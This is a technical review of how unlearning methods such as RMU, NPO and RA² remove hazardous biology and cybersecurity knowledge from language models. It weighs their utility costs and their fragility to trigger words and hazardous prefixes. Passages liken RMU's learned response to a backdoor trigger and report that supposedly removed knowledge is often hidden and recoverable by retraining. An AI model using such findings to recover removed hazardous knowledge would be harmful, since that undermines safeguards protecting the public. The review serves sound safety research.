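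The refusal result shows that a model can become much less useful with little change in its MMLU score. Llama lost only 1.3 points of MMLU, yet by the study's measure it refused every harmless test instruction, even though the researchers had trained the refusal direction into its activations only on hazardous text. A retain term that matches activations on WikiText evidently doesn't protect every behaviour outside the forget set.

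Random directions can also have side effects, though usually smaller ones. One random run on Zephyr-7B halved the model's score on naming capitals. In another test, Mistral-7B models had to label film reviews as positive or negative. After unlearning with a random target, one model gave neither label for 93.2% of the positive reviews, although the original model always gave one. A model from another random run, tested on negative reviews, failed to give a label only 0.5% of the time. MMLU was 51.3% for the first model and 55.9% for the second. The lower score reflects some of the damage, but it doesn't show that the first model could no longer do a one-word task. Anyone who relies on RMU to preserve instruction following should probably test several random seeds.

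The random target has to stay fixed throughout training, at least in this version of the method. With one random vector for the whole run, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the model's activations on WMDP text hardly changed. This makes sense because the average squared distance to a changing target is smallest at the mean of the targets. Random vectors that point equally in all directions average to zero, so the original activation h_0 minimizes that distance.

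That result may not carry over to standard RMU. The standard target has no h_0 term, and every entry of u is positive, so different draws do not cancel out. Their average has a length of about 0.87, so the average target has a length of about 5.6 when c is 6.5. Redrawing u at each step might therefore still make the model forget.

The concept vectors also don't replace training. *Beyond Forgetting* added the same kind of vector to a model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights. This changed the model's truthfulness, but its WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed the same or fell together. Training on both forget and retain text separated hazardous knowledge from the rest, which pushing activations in a chosen direction didn't do by itself.

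### Which texts, and how many

Li and colleagues preferred WikiText to in-domain retain text, which would seem better suited to preserving harmless biology, because retain text close to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. This happens because RMU's two losses conflict when the texts are similar. The forget loss pushes activations on virology papers to move, while the retain loss penalizes changes to very similar activations on general biology papers. With a heavy retain weight, training more easily leaves activations on the forget text close to where they started.

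WikiText avoids most of this conflict but gives harmless biology knowledge little direct protection. In-domain retain text should protect it better but also reduce forgetting. Doshi and Stickland's all-Wikipedia experiment is consistent with this explanation, but they also changed the forget set, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the retain data.

The amount of retain text seems to matter surprisingly little. Ling and colleagues trained RA² with subsets of 500 WikiText examples and repeated the smaller subsets so that the total number of presentations stayed the same:

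| Distinct retain examples | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 |
| 250 | 52.9 |
| 100 | 55.9 |
| 50 | 54.9 |
| 25 | 56.0 |

Twenty-five examples worked almost as well as 500. The dip at 250 may come from chance differences between runs. It is hard to explain as a lack of data, because the smaller subsets were drawn from those 250 examples and did better.

The retain term probably protects knowledge by preserving the general way the trained layers process text, since 25 Wikipedia passages can't cover the 57 subjects in MMLU fact by fact. Each token in a retain passage gives the layer an activation to reproduce. If the passages averaged 200 tokens, they would supply 5,000 activations, which is more than the number of entries in each activation. That could be enough to prevent most changes that would affect ordinary English, though perhaps not changes that affect only rare kinds of text.

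Unlearning doesn't need much text. Li and colleagues' settings use at most 2,000 forget passages. RA² on Qwen3-8B ran for 180 training steps with one passage per batch, so it used at most 180 forget passages of up to 512 tokens each, and biology accuracy fell by 45 points. The layer probably learns to recognise a type of text and redirect its activations, which takes far fewer examples than finding and removing thousands of separate facts.

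In another experiment, Ling and colleagues split the biology forget set into four parts and trained on them one after another, with 150 steps for each:

| Parts used so far | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 31.6 | 55.6 |
| 3 | 29.7 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 53.3 |

The first half of the forget text produced most of the forgetting. The second half lowered the biology score by another 4.2 points and the MMLU score by 2.2 points. Because each added part of the text also added 150 training steps, the experiment can't separate the effect of more text from that of longer training. It does show that training with a bounded forget loss and a retain term can keep eroding general knowledge after most of the forgetting is done.

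### Output losses that also fade

The gradient of RMU's forget loss shrinks as activations approach their target. If that is an important part of RMU's advantage, a loss on the model's outputs whose gradient shrinks in a similar way should do nearly as well. Wang and colleagues designed two such losses.

Their confidence-weighted gradient ascent, or weighted GA, multiplies the push on each token by a power of the token's current probability. If token i has probability p_i, the loss is

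$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i\right]$$

Here α is the strength of the weighting, not the retain weight. The push fades as intended only if each training step treats p_i^α as a constant. The push on the correct token's logit is then p_i^α(1 − p_i), compared with 1 − p_i in plain GA. It is largest at p_i = α/(α + 1), about 0.83 for α = 5, and falls to almost zero once the model gives the token a low probability.

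Token-wise NPO applies NPO's weight to each token separately. With p_{0,i} for the token's original probability, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{2p_i^\beta}{p_i^\beta + p_{0,i}^\beta}$$

Ordinary NPO gives the whole answer a single weight. Suppose an answer has two tokens, "was" and "Paris", that both started at probability 0.9. Unlearning has lowered "was" to 0.1 but left "Paris" at 0.9. With β = 1, ordinary NPO gives both tokens a weight of 0.2, so it only weakly lowers the probability of "Paris", even though that probability hasn't fallen yet. Token-wise NPO weights each token separately, giving "was" 0.2 and "Paris" 1.

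The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a token that started at probability 0.9, with α = 5 and β = 4, two of the settings from the TOFU experiments.

| Current probability | GA | Weighted GA | Token-wise NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.087 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

Plain GA pushes nine times as hard on a token when its probability is 0.1 as when it was 0.9, while the other two have practically stopped. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of weighted GA as a form of early stopping. The weights don't reliably pick out the informative words. In an answer about a literary prize, token-wise NPO gave a small weight to part of the prize's name and a relatively large one to "his". The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from stopping in time rather than from targeting the words that contain the information to be forgotten.

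The strength of the weighting in weighted GA, set by α, makes a large difference. To test forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictional authors, Wang and colleagues blended each unlearned Llama-2-7B with the original model until most of its extraction strength on the retained data had returned. Extraction strength on the forget set, 0.83 before unlearning, was 0.60 at α = 0.05 and 0.02 at α = 4, while extraction strength on the retained data was 0.76 in both cases. Ordinary NPO never got below 0.54 on the forget set with any β they tried. But on rephrased answers, weighted GA at α = 4 only reduced the forget score from 0.31 to 0.30, so the blended model apparently retained much of the content even though it no longer reproduced the original wording.

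A reweighted output loss may preserve utility as well as RMU on some tests. Weighted GA retained far more than RMU on the larger TOFU tasks, and two versions of GA with token weights scored slightly higher than RMU on MMLU in the hazardous-knowledge experiment by Yang and colleagues. The MMLU difference is within the uncertainty, but it doesn't support the idea that activation targets are necessary for preserving world knowledge. A forgetting gradient that weakens as unlearning proceeds, combined with a well-tuned retain term, might be enough.

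RMU and weighted GA could still differ on tests that require written answers. NPO's push to forget also weakens during training, yet Qwen2.5-14B lost all ability to solve GSM8K problems after NPO unlearning. Weighted GA can also change the layers that turn activations into words, unless the experimenter freezes them. The most useful experiment would be to remove hazardous knowledge with each method, match how much the two models forget, and then test both on GSM8K and IFEval. Freezing the same layers in both models would show whether RMU still benefits from its random target.

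## Harmless questions close to the removed subject

A model can keep a good MMLU score after unlearning and still fail harmless questions that resemble the removed material. Li and colleagues saw this in their first experiments with RMU. Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score barely changed, and its accuracy in college biology and college computer science held up, but it lost much of its accuracy in introductory virology and computer security.

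Unlearning also removed some knowledge that the model was meant to keep. "The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" sorts knowledge into three levels: weapons themselves, such as instructions for making smallpox; precursors, such as expert virology; and basic knowledge that the model should keep. The aim was to remove the precursors so that the model could not provide the weapons knowledge. One example of basic knowledge is that ransomware is a type of malware, which is about the level of an introductory course in computer security.

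Unlearning did not preserve college biology scores in every model. In the paper that introduced RSV, Dang and colleagues applied RMU and NPO (with a KL retain term) to two other models. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, RMU | Llama-3-8B, NPO | Mistral-7B, RMU | Mistral-7B, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 31.4 | 27.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| MMLU | 60.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| College biology | 34.7 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 32.6 |
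| Computer security | 29.0 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 35.0 |

After RMU, Mistral-7B still answered 58.2% of MMLU correctly but did no better than guessing on college biology. NPO did no less damage overall. The college biology test has only 144 questions and the computer security test 100, so the differences between the two methods could all be due to chance. But every score in the last two rows is within ten points of guessing, a heavy loss in subjects that the developers would want to keep.

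### How one word can derail an answer

A low subject score could mean that the model has lost basic biology knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but can't use it when a question contains words from the forget set. To test the second possibility, Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions on all subjects and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. If anything, this change should make the questions easier, because a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most of them. The original Zephyr-7B did score slightly higher on the altered questions.

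The table's last column shows the effect of their remedy, which adds random noise during training. "Squared error" and "KL" are two kinds of retain term.

| Method, on Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with inserted word | Same, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
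| NPO, KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, squared error | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| SimNPO, KL | 26.8 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO, squared error | 27.1 | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

Altering the questions with one irrelevant word lowered the RMU model's score by 9.5 points and the output-loss models' scores by more. RMU led NPO with a KL term by one point on ordinary MMLU and by 18 points on the altered questions, but it led NPO with squared error by only four.

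The NPO models still worked in general. Given eight worked examples, the NPO model with a KL term solved 40.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 40.8% for RMU and 42.2% for the original model. NPO therefore doesn't always destroy a model's written reasoning, although Fan and colleagues found a score of zero for it on Qwen2.5-14B.

Dang and colleagues explain the fragility by analogy with a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. In RMU, the forget set is the tampered data, words from it are the triggers, and the random vector c·u is the response that training unintentionally attaches to them. The retain term acts as a defence by teaching the model to behave normally on other text.

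RMU's training method makes this plausible. Its forget loss pushes the activations of every token in a forget passage toward a random target, including those of ordinary words like "the" and "of", while its retain loss keeps the activations of the same words in Wikipedia articles close to their original values. To satisfy both, the model must treat an ordinary word differently depending on what came before it. It probably learns something like "redirect everything after virology terms", and a single such term in a harmless question can be enough to trigger the redirection.

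Two further results fit this account. Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the steering coefficient c rose, so a stronger learned response does more damage when something triggers it. Two-word phrases from the forget documents also did more damage when they were typical of those documents. RSV was about as fragile as RMU, even though it shifts each activation by a random vector instead of sending them all to one point, so the single shared target is probably not the cause.

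Dang and colleagues use another argument to extend the account to output-loss methods. They show that adding a little random noise to an activation raises the expected prediction loss if the loss curves upward around that activation. They infer from this that methods that raise the loss directly have much the same effect as noise. But their derivation doesn't show that everything that raises the loss acts like noise. The large drops for NPO and SimNPO in the table are better evidence that these methods create triggers too.

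### Adding noise to the retain activations

Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain term. At each training step it adds fresh random noise δ to the frozen model's activations, so RMU's retain loss for a token becomes

$$\lVert h_\theta(t) - (h_0(t) + \delta)\rVert^2$$

For RMU on Zephyr-7B, adding noise recovered 5 of the 12.5 points between the unlearned and original models on the altered questions. Among simpler measures, weight decay, which keeps weights small, recovered 2.4 points, and dropout, which randomly switches off some entries during training, recovered 2.1. Most of the other unlearning methods gained more from noise than RMU did.

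The gains for RMU were larger on the other two models. Accuracy with the inserted word rose from 34.4% to 47.3% on Llama-3-8B and from 27.2% to 42.2% on Mistral-7B. The college biology score rose from 34.7% to 60.4% on Llama and from 25.0% to 38.1% on Mistral. WMDP accuracy didn't change on Mistral, so weaker forgetting alone doesn't explain the better biology score there, and at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable.

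It is less clear why the noise works. Dang and colleagues derive the probability that an inserted word no longer raises the loss. Let η be the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, ν the variance of the added noise, and r the ratio of the loss's sensitivity with the word to its sensitivity without it. The probability is then about

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right)$$

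The published formula has 1 + r in place of the second square root, apparently an algebra error that doesn't affect the general conclusions. If ν = η and r = 1, the probability is 30%, and with four times as much noise it is 39%. It never exceeds 50%, so the protection is modest even in theory.

A more serious problem is the theorem's assumption that the trained model's own activations become noisy. With RMU, the noise is only in the target, and averaging over it gives

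$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_0 - \delta\rVert^2 = \lVert h_\theta - h_0\rVert^2 + d\,\nu$$

where d is the number of entries in an activation. The last term is a constant, so on average the noise does not change the direction of training. Any benefit has to come from the individual steps being more erratic. One possibility is that Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, takes shorter steps along the useful direction when gradients are noisy, which would weaken both forgetting and its side effects. WMDP accuracy did rise by 1.6 points for RMU on Zephyr, but that explanation doesn't fit the Mistral result.

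Adding noise did not help RMU against longer insertions. Dang and colleagues inserted phrases of 2, 4, 8 and 16 words that were typical of the forget documents. RMU's accuracy on Zephyr fell with length, from 52.7% to 48.3%, 44.6% and 41.8%, and noise made it slightly worse at every length. Without noise, RMU did better than every version of NPO and SimNPO at each length. The best of those, NPO with squared error, fell from 44.3% to 36.3%. Noise helped most of the other methods. SimNPO with squared error gained 11 to 25 points and overtook RMU at every length, although in three of the four cases it had also forgotten less.

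However, models trained with noise were less secure, because they recovered the hazardous knowledge faster when Dang and colleagues retrained them on forget text.

### Hazardous context before an ordinary question

Ling and colleagues use three tests of forget-adjacent utility, all of which leave the harmless question and its right answer unchanged:

- **Inserted word:** the altered MMLU questions described above.
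- **Hazardous prefix:** a complete WMDP question with its answer comes first, followed by an MMLU question. In one example, a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks precedes a problem in abstract algebra. Only the answer to the second question counts.
- **Context label:** a single line, "Context label: biosecurity risk", comes before a harmless question, which may be about something like accounting. A matching version has the label "general biology".

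The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs. RA² is the paper's own method. On Zephyr-7B, RMU and RA² scored nearly the same on ordinary MMLU.

| Method | Zephyr-7B: inserted word | Hazardous prefix | Context label | Qwen3-8B: inserted word | Hazardous prefix | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 64.1 |
| GA | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 31.7 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
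| GradDiff | 47.3 | 27.1 | 41.1 | 49.2 | 34.3 | 42.7 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 48.4 |
| RA² | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

The hazardous prefix did by far the most damage on Zephyr. The original model scored 30.9 points above guessing on this test. RMU kept 15% of that margin, GradDiff 7% and RA² 56%. If someone asked the RMU model one question about biological attacks and then one about algebra, its algebra answer would be hardly better than a guess.

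The context-label results are less reliable. Nearly all the single-run scores that Ling and colleagues report for this test are multiples of 1/64, after rounding, which suggests that it has only 64 questions. The standard error would then be about six points, and averaging over ten training runs doesn't reduce it, because every run is tested on the same questions. This error probably explains why RA² appears to beat the original Zephyr.

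Ling and colleagues asked several unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. RMU and RMU-LAT both named chlorophyll. When the researchers added a note before the question saying that it appeared in a biosecurity risk review and that nobody needed operational instructions, RMU wrote "This is a saaaa" and RMU-LAT produced a string of slashes and stray letters. RA² still answered chlorophyll. Gradient ascent had produced only punctuation even without the note.

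A second question, about which blood cells carry oxygen, gave similar results. After the note, RMU produced a garbled sentence about people involved in accidents in 2019. RA² correctly answered red blood cells, though it repeated a few words and stopped mid-sentence.

RMU's advantage over GradDiff is clearer in a larger test than in the multiple-choice scores. The models wrote out the text of each answer to 500 questions with a hazardous prefix. Ling and colleagues scored each reply by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its wording matches the right answer in the same order.

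| Method | ROUGE-L after a hazardous prefix | Empty, very short or repetitive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9 | 0% |
| GA | 0.0 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 100% |
| RMU | 18.1 | 0% |
| RMU-LAT | 5.5 | 1.8% |
| RA² | 21.0 | 0% |

RMU kept about two thirds of the original score, while GradDiff produced no usable answers. On multiple choice, the two were only 2.4 points apart. GradDiff also failed completely on 500 questions that had only a word inserted, and it scored zero on an open-ended version of TruthfulQA. It had therefore probably lost the ability to generate usable text on any subject, not just near the removed one.

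### Sending activations somewhere useful

RMU moves the activations on forget text to a region that ordinary text never reaches. Ling and colleagues think this causes the trouble with harmless questions, because if one triggers the same shift, the later layers receive activations they can't process. RA² is meant to move the activations to regions that the later layers can already process.

It first collects activations on WikiText at one layer and picks 5,000 that are spread as widely as possible. These are the anchors, and training keeps updating them. For each forget token, RA² finds the nearest few anchors by angle (three on Zephyr) and reduces

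$$L_{\text{attract}} = \sum_j a_j\,\big(1 - \cos(h, r_j)\big), \qquad a_j \propto e^{-(1-\cos(h,\,r_j))}$$

where h is the token's activation, r_j is an anchor and the weights a_j add up to 1. A retain term one layer higher keeps activations on ordinary text near their original values.

A forget token at (1, 0) might have two nearby anchors, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Its cosines with them are 0.8 and 0.6, which give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the token moves toward (0.71, 0.69), between the two anchors. A token that started somewhere else would have different anchors and a different destination, whereas RMU would send both tokens to the same place.

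This should make the later layers process a virology term as if it were nearby ordinary text. The specific knowledge is lost, but the activation still looks normal. The choice of neighbours also affects forgetting. When Ling and colleagues instead pulled every token toward a weighted average of all the anchors, WMDP accuracy was 47.1%, so the model had forgotten little.

A geometric argument supports the idea. If ordinary activations near a forget token lie in a flat patch with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, nearly any random push leads out of the patch. For example, if the patch had 100 of Zephyr's 4,096 dimensions, about 98% of a random vector's squared length would lie in directions outside it. GA and NPO also leave the patch unless their gradients lie along it. The argument doesn't show that leaving the patch lowers accuracy on harmless questions, which has to be tested by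 experiment.

To test it, Ling and colleagues varied only the direction of the push in RA². At 0° the push is straight toward the anchors, and at 180° it is straight away from them. At 90° the push is random and perpendicular to the direction of the anchors, which is the closest equivalent to RMU.

| Angle | WMDP | Inserted word | Hazardous prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.6 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| 30° | 29.1 | 56.8 | 33.8 |
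| 60° | 29.7 | 55.7 | 28.3 |
| 90° | 28.5 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| 120° | 27.8 | 32.4 | 25.2 |
| 150° | 29.4 | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| 180° | 29.3 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

Clean MMLU stayed at about 57% throughout and forgetting hardly changed, but accuracy with an inserted word fell from 57.2% to the level of guessing. Pushing away from the anchors at a third of the usual strength lowered WMDP to 29.3%, while pushing toward them at the same strength left it at 53.2%. A researcher who tuned a method on WMDP and MMLU alone could well choose the wrong direction, because it scores just as well on both and needs less strength.

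Results from a single angle can still be misleading. Reversing the random vector from +90° to −90° lowered the result with an inserted word from 46.7% to 30.3%. Random targets that look equivalent may therefore leave a model more or less fragile, and RMU's results on questions close to the removed subject probably depend partly on its random seed.

Direction explains only part of RA²'s lead over RMU. With its default settings, one RA² model scored 43.0% after a hazardous prefix, with a WMDP average of 28.3%. Lowering its retain weight from 260 to 80 reduced the WMDP average only to 27.7% but cut the prefix score to 29.3%, about the same as RMU's. In another set of runs, raising the attraction strength by a third had a similar effect. Moving toward the anchors therefore makes it possible to keep harmless answers intact, but only with suitable settings. Ling and colleagues report no comparable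 search for settings that would help RMU on this test.

On Qwen3-8B, RA² scored 6.1 points higher than RMU after a hazardous prefix because it did less damage to the model overall. It was already 9.3 points ahead on ordinary MMLU, and the prefix lowered its accuracy more, by 16 points from its MMLU score compared with 12.8 for RMU.

### Combined requests and overlapping material

BLUR is a benchmark for cases where forget and retain material overlap. Some of its prompts combine a question the model should no longer answer with one it should still answer. Ling and colleagues measured how much of the original model's wording each unlearned model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

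| Method | Forget question alone (lower is better) | Retain question alone | Retain answer in a combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.238 |
| GA with KL penalty | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.080 |
| GradDiff | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.021 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.057 |
| SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.104 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.129 |
| RA² | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.167 |

RMU did better on combined prompts than every output-loss method here. It kept 54% of the original model's score, compared with 24% for NPO and 9% for GradDiff, and GradDiff had also forgotten less. Most of RMU's lead over NPO already existed when the questions were asked separately. In a combined prompt, even the original model reproduced only 24% of its separate answer, compared with 23% for RMU and 30% for NPO. By this measure, the extra question harmed RMU no more than it harmed the original model. These ratios are rough,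 because such low scores come partly from common words that any two answers share.

Another way to deal with overlap is to disturb less of each activation. SRMU, a variant meant for overlapping material, does this by concentrating its push on the entries that matter most for forget text. In theory, this should do less harm to the model's answers to harmless questions that share only a few features with the forget set. But SRMU still doesn't give the activations a target that the later layers can use, and Ling and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

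They did run KUDA, which has a similar aim. KUDA locates the relevant knowledge in the network and restricts its changes to directions that should hardly affect retain text. On Zephyr it scored 55.3% on MMLU, close to RMU's score, but only about 23% when the questions contained either an inserted word or a hazardous prefix. Protecting the retain text evidently did not protect questions that mix in a little of the forget set. SRMU works differently and might do better, but it would need the same tests before anyone could rely on it.

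### Output-loss methods fail here too

Like RMU, every output-loss method in the tests above lost accuracy when hazardous words appeared near a harmless question. RMU scored higher than GradDiff on all three of Ling and colleagues' tests. With an inserted word, it led by 5.3 points on both models, about the same as its lead on ordinary MMLU. After a hazardous prefix, the lead shrank to 2.4 points on Zephyr, where neither method scored much better than guessing, but grew to 10.2 on Qwen.

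The damage seems to take different forms. In the context-label test, Ling and colleagues measured how much further a model's answer scores drift from the original's under the biosecurity label than under the harmless one. On Qwen the extra drift was 4.84 for RMU and 0.16 for GradDiff, even though their accuracy was almost the same. RMU's answers changed a lot with the label, while GradDiff was about equally far from the original model under both. GradDiff's low figure therefore doesn't show that it preserves abilities better, since a model equally damaged under both labels has no extra drift.

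RMU sometimes loses its lead to NPO. Ling and colleagues report one NPO model on Zephyr that scored 45.3% after a hazardous prefix, compared with 29.4% for RMU in a related run. The NPO model also scored three points higher with an inserted word. It had forgotten slightly less, with a WMDP average of 29.9% against RMU's 27.0%, and small differences in forgetting can accompany large differences on the prefix test. But weaker forgetting can't explain the result on Mistral-7B, where NPO removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU and still scored higher with an inserted word, by 31.4% to 27.2%.

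Settings again seem to matter more than the choice of method. With an inserted word, NPO on Zephyr scored 29.4% or 43.2% in experiments by Dang and colleagues, depending on the retain term, and 54.5% in experiments by Ling and colleagues. Adding the anchors and retain term of RA² raised NPO's prefix score further, to 49.1%, and SimNPO's from 33.6% to 44.0%. The evidence therefore suggests that RMU is usually more robust than GradDiff close to the removed subject, but not that it is usually more robust than NPO.

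### Whether some loss is an acceptable price

One could argue that a model without dangerous virology will inevitably be a little worse at harmless virology, and that this is an acceptable loss if it makes a biological weapon harder to build. This argument has some merit, because no sharp line separates introductory from expert virology, and a developer who is unsure where to draw it might prefer to remove too much. Most people also rarely ask about virology at either level.

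The average loss of accuracy depends on who uses the model. Suppose that a forget-set word lowers accuracy by 12 points whenever it appears in a prompt. If it appears in 1% of harmless prompts, average accuracy falls by 0.12 points, which is too small to notice. In a public health office where half of the prompts mention a pathogen, the average falls by six points.

Li and colleagues warned that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They therefore based WMDP mainly on offensive knowledge and tried to leave out defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures. They also suggested giving approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, access to the original model while everyone else gets the unlearned one.

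Separate access would help a virologist who knows that the ordinary model is unsuitable. It would do little for an accountant whose document happens to carry a biosecurity label, or for a student who asks about chlorophyll after a question about pathogens. The reply applies to the loss of knowledge close to a weapon. In many of these failures, though, the model still has the harmless knowledge but can't use it in that context, and a wrong answer to an algebra problem doesn't make anyone safer.

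A model that kept giving confused answers after a conversation turned to weapons might still be useful, because an attacker could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. It would be a crude safeguard, though, since the attacker could start a new conversation. Keeping harmless answers intact also doesn't seem to require giving up the removal of hazardous knowledge. When Ling and colleagues put a harmless question before a hazardous one, RA² scored 29.6% on the biology questions and 25.3% on the cybersecurity ones, compared with 27.7% on both for RMU.

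The trade-off may be worse in real use than in these tests. All of the prompts are short, and Ling and colleagues point out that results could differ with long conversations and retrieved documents. In those settings, a single mention of a virus can stay in the model's context for thousands of words, and it may come from a web page the user never read.

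## Inspection of activations and weights after unlearning

An RMU model can fail an algebra problem that follows a question about pathogens, even though it retains the ability to do algebra. Inspection of unlearned models suggests that much of the hazardous knowledge also remains, which matters because hiding knowledge may do less damage to a model's general abilities than removing it.

### A large vector that carries no information

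The clearest example is the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released after applying RMU. On hazardous prompts, its activations differ sharply from the original model's starting at the output of layer 7, where the forget loss acts, and they also become much longer there. RMU seems to have trained the early layers to add a large vector when the text looks hazardous, with one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and to add almost nothing otherwise. The vector carries no useful information, but it is so large that it makes up most of the later layers' input. Asked about a mutation in influenza, the model writes "The" twice and then a long run of blank lines.

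If this account is right, a recipe or a history question comes through unharmed because nothing in it triggers the vector.

Li and colleagues found some support for this in Yi-34B. After about 200 steps of unlearning, activations on the forget text suddenly became much longer. On harmless biology papers and programming text, neither used in training, they stayed roughly as long as in the original model. But the same model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on MMLU's virology questions and from 84% to 46% on computer security. Average length is a crude measure because a few disturbed tokens can spoil an answer without changing the average much, and the harmless biology papers excluded the topics closest to the forget set.

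Much of the knowledge that RMU had removed from the released Zephyr model was recoverable, more of it in biology than in cybersecurity. Some was not recovered, so RMU must do more than add a disturbance. RMU may have retrained the neurons that used to supply hazardous knowledge so that they now produce the vector instead. Preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

### Why linear probes found so little

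An earlier result by Li and colleagues seems to contradict this. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer to WMDP questions from the model's activations at each layer. Such probes can detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, for example because it refuses to answer. After training on half of the questions, the probes' accuracy on the other half was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does not merely hide the information superficially.

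The two findings are compatible because a probe reads activations, while the knowledge is stored in the weights. To answer a question about a virus, the model has to retrieve facts as the text passes through its layers. If the disturbance at layer 7 prevents the later layers from doing this, the answer never appears in any activation, and a probe can't detect it even if the weights that store the facts are intact.

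The probe results rule out one very weak form of hiding, in which unlearning only adds the same vector to every activation. That would leave the differences between activations unchanged, so a linear probe could still use them. Low accuracy at every layer therefore suggests that the model fails to work out the answer, not just that something hides it at the end.

Li and colleagues had changed only three layers, and for that reason they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In a test, further training on the cybersecurity forget text also restored the accuracy lost with CUT, the first version of their method.

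### How far the changes reach

Activations show how a model processes particular prompts. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how unlearning changes the relation between a model's weights and whole bodies of text. Their measure is based on Fisher information, which here means how sensitive the model's predictions on a text are to each weight. For weight i, they take the gradient of the prediction loss L on each passage x, square it, and average over the passages in a body of text C:

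$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They then compare the list of sensitivities F before unlearning with the list F′ afterwards:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\lVert F - F' \rVert}{\lVert F \rVert} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and unlearning changes their sensitivities from (3, 4) to (3, 4.5). The difference has length 0.5 and the original list has length 5, so the shift is 10%.

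They calculate the shift for three kinds of text. For the WMDP task, these are the forget text, adjacent text (general biology and programming) and generic text from WikiText. Ideally, the shift would be large for the forget text and close to zero for the other two. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with perplexity as a multiple of its value before unlearning.

| Method | Shift, forget | Shift, adjacent | Shift, generic | Perplexity, forget | Perplexity, adjacent | Perplexity, generic |
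|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 4,000 | 175 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 |
| GradDiff | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 115 |
| GA | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 630 |

(The paper's summary rounds RMU's first two perplexity figures to 10,000 and 100. Its detailed results are base-10 logarithms, which average 3.60 and 2.24 and so give 4,000 and 175.)

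RMU's 0.24% shift on generic text is effectively zero, since methods that left the model practically untouched produced about the same shift. This fits the small MMLU losses in many RMU experiments. However, WikiText is also RMU's usual retain set, so RMU's training most directly protects this kind of text.

The result for adjacent text is much less reassuring. For biology alone, RMU's shift was 5.98% on the forget text and 6.03% on harmless papers. Perplexity rose about 2,500-fold on the hazardous papers and 1,200-fold on the harmless ones, so RMU evidently disrupted the model on most biology papers. It was more selective in computing, where perplexity rose 6,300-fold on the forget text but only 26-fold on ordinary programming text. The overall gap of one percentage point between the forget and adjacent shifts comes entirely from computing, and it is uncertain because the confidence intervals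 for the two computing shifts overlap. A separate check with other settings did find a gap of 0.85 points for biology.

The perplexity figures also show that the methods fail differently. If the original perplexity on the forget text was about 10, RMU raised it to about 40,000. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,000, so the RMU model predicts hazardous text only slightly better than chance. The NPO model does vastly worse than chance because it has learned to give the correct tokens extremely low probability. NPO's gradient is supposed to shrink before that happens, but it may have shrunk too slowly at the β of 0.1 used here.

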